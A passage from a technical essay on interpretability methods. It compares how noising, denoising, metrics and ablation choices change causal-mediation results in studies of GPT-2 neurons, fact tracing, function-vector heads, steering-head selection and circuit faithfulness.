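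Most of this gap could come from the metric. Suppose that 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.048, regardless of which others are patched. Each has a separate effect of 0.048, and these add up to 4.8. Patching all 100 multiplies the ratio by about 109, for a joint effect of about 108. On a logarithmic scale, which is the scale of a logit difference, the neurons would not interact.

With many small contributions of this kind, the separate effects should add up to roughly log(1 + joint effect). The last column gives this value for each model.

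| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Sum expected without interaction on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled GPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

For GPT-2 small, the metric alone would produce a gap of 107.6, compared with the actual 108.3. The expected sum is approximate, and it would be lower with a total effect that varies between prompts, as it does here.

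In a linear network, counting overlapping paths more than once makes the sum of the separate effects larger than the joint effect, so overlap can't explain a sum that is too small. The paths overlap because a changed entry in one layer passes through the residual stream to the same entry in the next, so patching either one includes much of the same path. Vig and colleagues saw this as vertical stripes in their heatmaps, where neurons with the same index had similar effects in successive layers.

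Double counting could, however, hide real synergy. If the sum of 4.0 counted every path twice, the neurons' own contributions would be only 2.0, and more than half of the expected 4.7 would have to come from interaction. The published totals don't show how much double counting there is. Repeating the measurements with a logit difference would remove the distortion caused by the metric, and patching one layer at a time would reduce the overlap.

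The metric may also explain why heads seemed to act independently while neurons did not. Patching all the heads together gave an effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The total effect on Winobias was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and for such a small change the ratio and logarithmic scales give nearly the same result. The difference between heads and neurons is therefore partly due to the size of the effects, which was small for heads and very large for neurons.

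Another finding was that patching 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching them all. The architecture guarantees something close to this, because the profession is the only word that changes and patching its embedding alone reproduces the entire run with "man". The embedding makes up 7.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 small (one of 13 sets). The embedding and the first hidden layer together contained 57% of the selected neurons.

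### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They used 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. To corrupt a prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how far the probability recovered. This method, which they called causal tracing, is a form of denoising, so it measures the pure indirect effect, here on the probability scale.

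Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost, although a recovered probability given in an appendix implies about 6.5. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the last token of the subject.

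The 6.6 points are the joint effect of up to ten neighbouring MLPs. Single MLPs had negligible effects, so the researchers restored them in windows of ten layers. Zhang and Nanda later compared such windows with the sum of single-layer effects. With the same kind of noise and the same metric, the peak for windows was 1.40 times the peak for summed effects with three layers, 1.75 times with five and 1.59 times with ten. Windows typically gave peaks at least 20% higher with other corruptions and metrics too, so the probability scale isn't the only cause. A peak in a window plot shows that several layers together can restore the answer, but the layer at its centre may not be able to do so alone.

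In another experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but froze the MLPs at the same token at their corrupted values. If L stands for the outputs of those MLPs, this measures a path-specific effect:

Y(a′, M(a), L(a′)) − Y(a′)

Freezing the MLPs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. This is good evidence that early states restore the answer through later MLPs.

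The drop caused by freezing the MLPs doesn't measure how much they contribute by themselves. Like a total indirect effect, it also includes any interaction between their response and the restored state.

### Other corruptions and metrics

Zhang and Nanda repeated the fact-tracing experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts drawn from the original dataset. They compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The formula for the effect is the same in both cases, but the rest of the model is in a different state. With windows of five layers, the MLPs' effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when noise was used, but the peak was hardly noticeable when the subject was replaced. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

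The metric affected which token seemed to matter. The table gives the summed effect at the subject's last token divided by the summed effect at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

The middle tokens had the larger effect when the experiment used noise and measured the logit difference, so the emphasis on the last token depends partly on measuring probabilities instead.

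Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's ordinary computation because it produces embeddings that didn't occur in training. On the names task, restoring the S-inhibition heads led to full recovery of the answer when the corrupted prompt used a real name, but only about half recovery when the corruption was noise. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave sharper peaks than adding noise. They don't dismiss results from noise as illusory. Meng and colleagues had found similar results with several distributions of noise, but comparing those distributions doesn't test whether noise is a suitable baseline.

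Both studies used only denoising, so neither reports the total indirect effect. Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that they found direct effects noisy and uninformative. If they used Pearl's definition, subtracting those direct effects from the total effect would have given the total indirect effects. Noising might well make single layers look even less important. This is an inference from McGrath and colleagues' experiments with a different model on factual prompts, in which later components made up for much of the damage from ablating a middle layer.

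### Editing as a test of localisation

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the weights of one middle MLP so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% but did worse on paraphrases of the question.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argue that successful editing is weak evidence for localisation, because it doesn't show that editing works better where the traced effect is stronger, that the traced component has to be the one edited, or that no other component would be a better choice. They found that editing can work better in layers that tracing doesn't identify.

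The definitions make this less surprising. Causal tracing inserts a value that the MLPs produce on the clean prompt, whereas editing makes an MLP produce a new value, optimised until the model gives the desired answer. That new value can change the output even if the component does the same thing on every ordinary prompt. Editing therefore shows that a component can control the answer, while tracing shows that its ordinary activation helps to restore it.

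### Agreement between subject and verb

In 2021 Finlayson and colleagues used mediation analysis to study the neurons involved in subject–verb agreement. The closest test of whether the definition matters comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who report a rank correlation of 0.996 between noising and denoising for attention heads in GPT-2 small. This suggests that the two methods would also rank neurons similarly when only one word changes from singular to plural, but it is an inference from heads to neurons and from a newer dataset to an older one.

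The high correlation may also reflect symmetry. If the dataset contains each change in both directions, singular to plural and plural to singular, the average pure and total effects must be equal on a logit-difference scale, for the same reason as when two names are swapped. This holds even if individual neurons interact strongly with the rest of the model on each pair.

### Function-vector heads

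Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model may continue with "dirty". Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few attention heads carry much of the information about the task. The sum of their outputs, called a function vector, can make the model perform the task in another context.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, re-examined these heads in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They corrupted the prompts by breaking the relation between the paired words, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts, m̄, and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer:

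Y(a′, m̄) − Y(a′)

This is close to a pure indirect effect, but the average removes whatever is specific to the individual prompt.

They also selected heads without intervening on the model. For each head, they tested whether its outputs were more similar for prompts about the same relation, such as antonyms, regardless of whether the prompts were in English, another language or multiple-choice form. The two methods shared between zero and four of their 20 highest-ranked heads, depending on the model.

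The heads with large indirect effects encoded the prompt format as well as the relation. In one test, the prompt combined antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty →". A function vector built from these heads on multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, while a vector built from heads chosen by similarity on the same prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. But function vectors had stronger effects when the source and test prompts had the same format.

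This result changes the interpretation of function vectors, which researchers had often taken to represent the relation itself. The comparison was between a causal effect and a measure of similarity, so it doesn't show that the choice between pure and total effects matters.

Noising is still worth trying because the heads chosen by similarity could strengthen a relation that was already in the prompt, though they had little effect when it was absent. The S-inhibition head L8H6 behaves similarly in the names task, with almost no pure effect and a large total one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads chosen by similarity may detect the task for other heads to carry out, or may be a backup. Noising them should lower the probability of the right answer if they detect the task, but noising them one at a time should do little if they are a backup.

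### Choosing heads to steer a model

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* by applying two definitions of the indirect effect to the same prompts. They wanted to find heads that could make a model refuse a request, flatter the user less or answer in verse. For verse, they ran the model on a request for prose and either set a head's output to zero or replaced it with the head's output on a request for verse. In both cases, the head's score was the log probability of the verse answer minus that of the prose answer.

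Patching gives a high score to heads that carry information about verse, while zeroing gives one to heads whose removal makes verse more likely, perhaps because they normally promote prose. The table shows how often steering the selected heads worked in Qwen-14B, averaged over many settings. One steering method adds the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to a head's output, and the other replaces the output with a scaled average.

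| Goal | Steering method | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by zeroing | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Add difference | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Refusal | Replace with average | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Less flattery | Add difference | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Less flattery | Replace with average | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Verse | Add difference | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Verse | Replace with average | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

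When steering replaced the heads' outputs, the heads chosen by zeroing did worse than random ones for all three goals. When steering added a difference instead, the heads chosen by zeroing did at least as well as those chosen by patching for two of the three goals. The better definition therefore depends on what the researcher will do with the heads.

### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in 2024 that faithfulness scores for circuits are not robust, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the scores vary with the ablation method. The invented model Y = r + 2m + 3rm shows how this can happen. Here m is the circuit and r is everything outside it. Both equal 1 on the clean prompt, so the full model outputs 6. The scores in the table are normalised as before, with the fully ablated model at 0% and the full model at 100%.

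| Value of ablated parts | Circuit only | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, outside the range of both prompts | 0 | −0.75 | 11% |
| 0, as on the corrupted prompt | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.5, the average of the two prompts | 4 | 2.25 | 47% |

The circuit is the same in every row, and without the product term 3rm it would score 67% for all three ablation values. The scores differ because the ablation value sets how strongly the rest of the model amplifies the circuit, and because it changes the fully ablated output used as the zero point. A zero ablation can resemble the first row, since zero may lie outside a component's usual range.

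The choice doesn't always matter this much. For the early MLPs in the greater-than circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation changed each pair's cross-interaction by at most 0.047 and never changed its sign. Both replacement values came from prompts whose first year ends in 01, so they were probably similar. Switching to zero ablation or to an average over general text would be a more demanding test.

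Scores also depend on whether the circuit's components recompute their outputs, as they do in the usual faithfulness test. An incomplete circuit can score poorly on that test but well when the researcher inserts its stored clean outputs into a corrupted run, because the components it leaves out helped produce those outputs.
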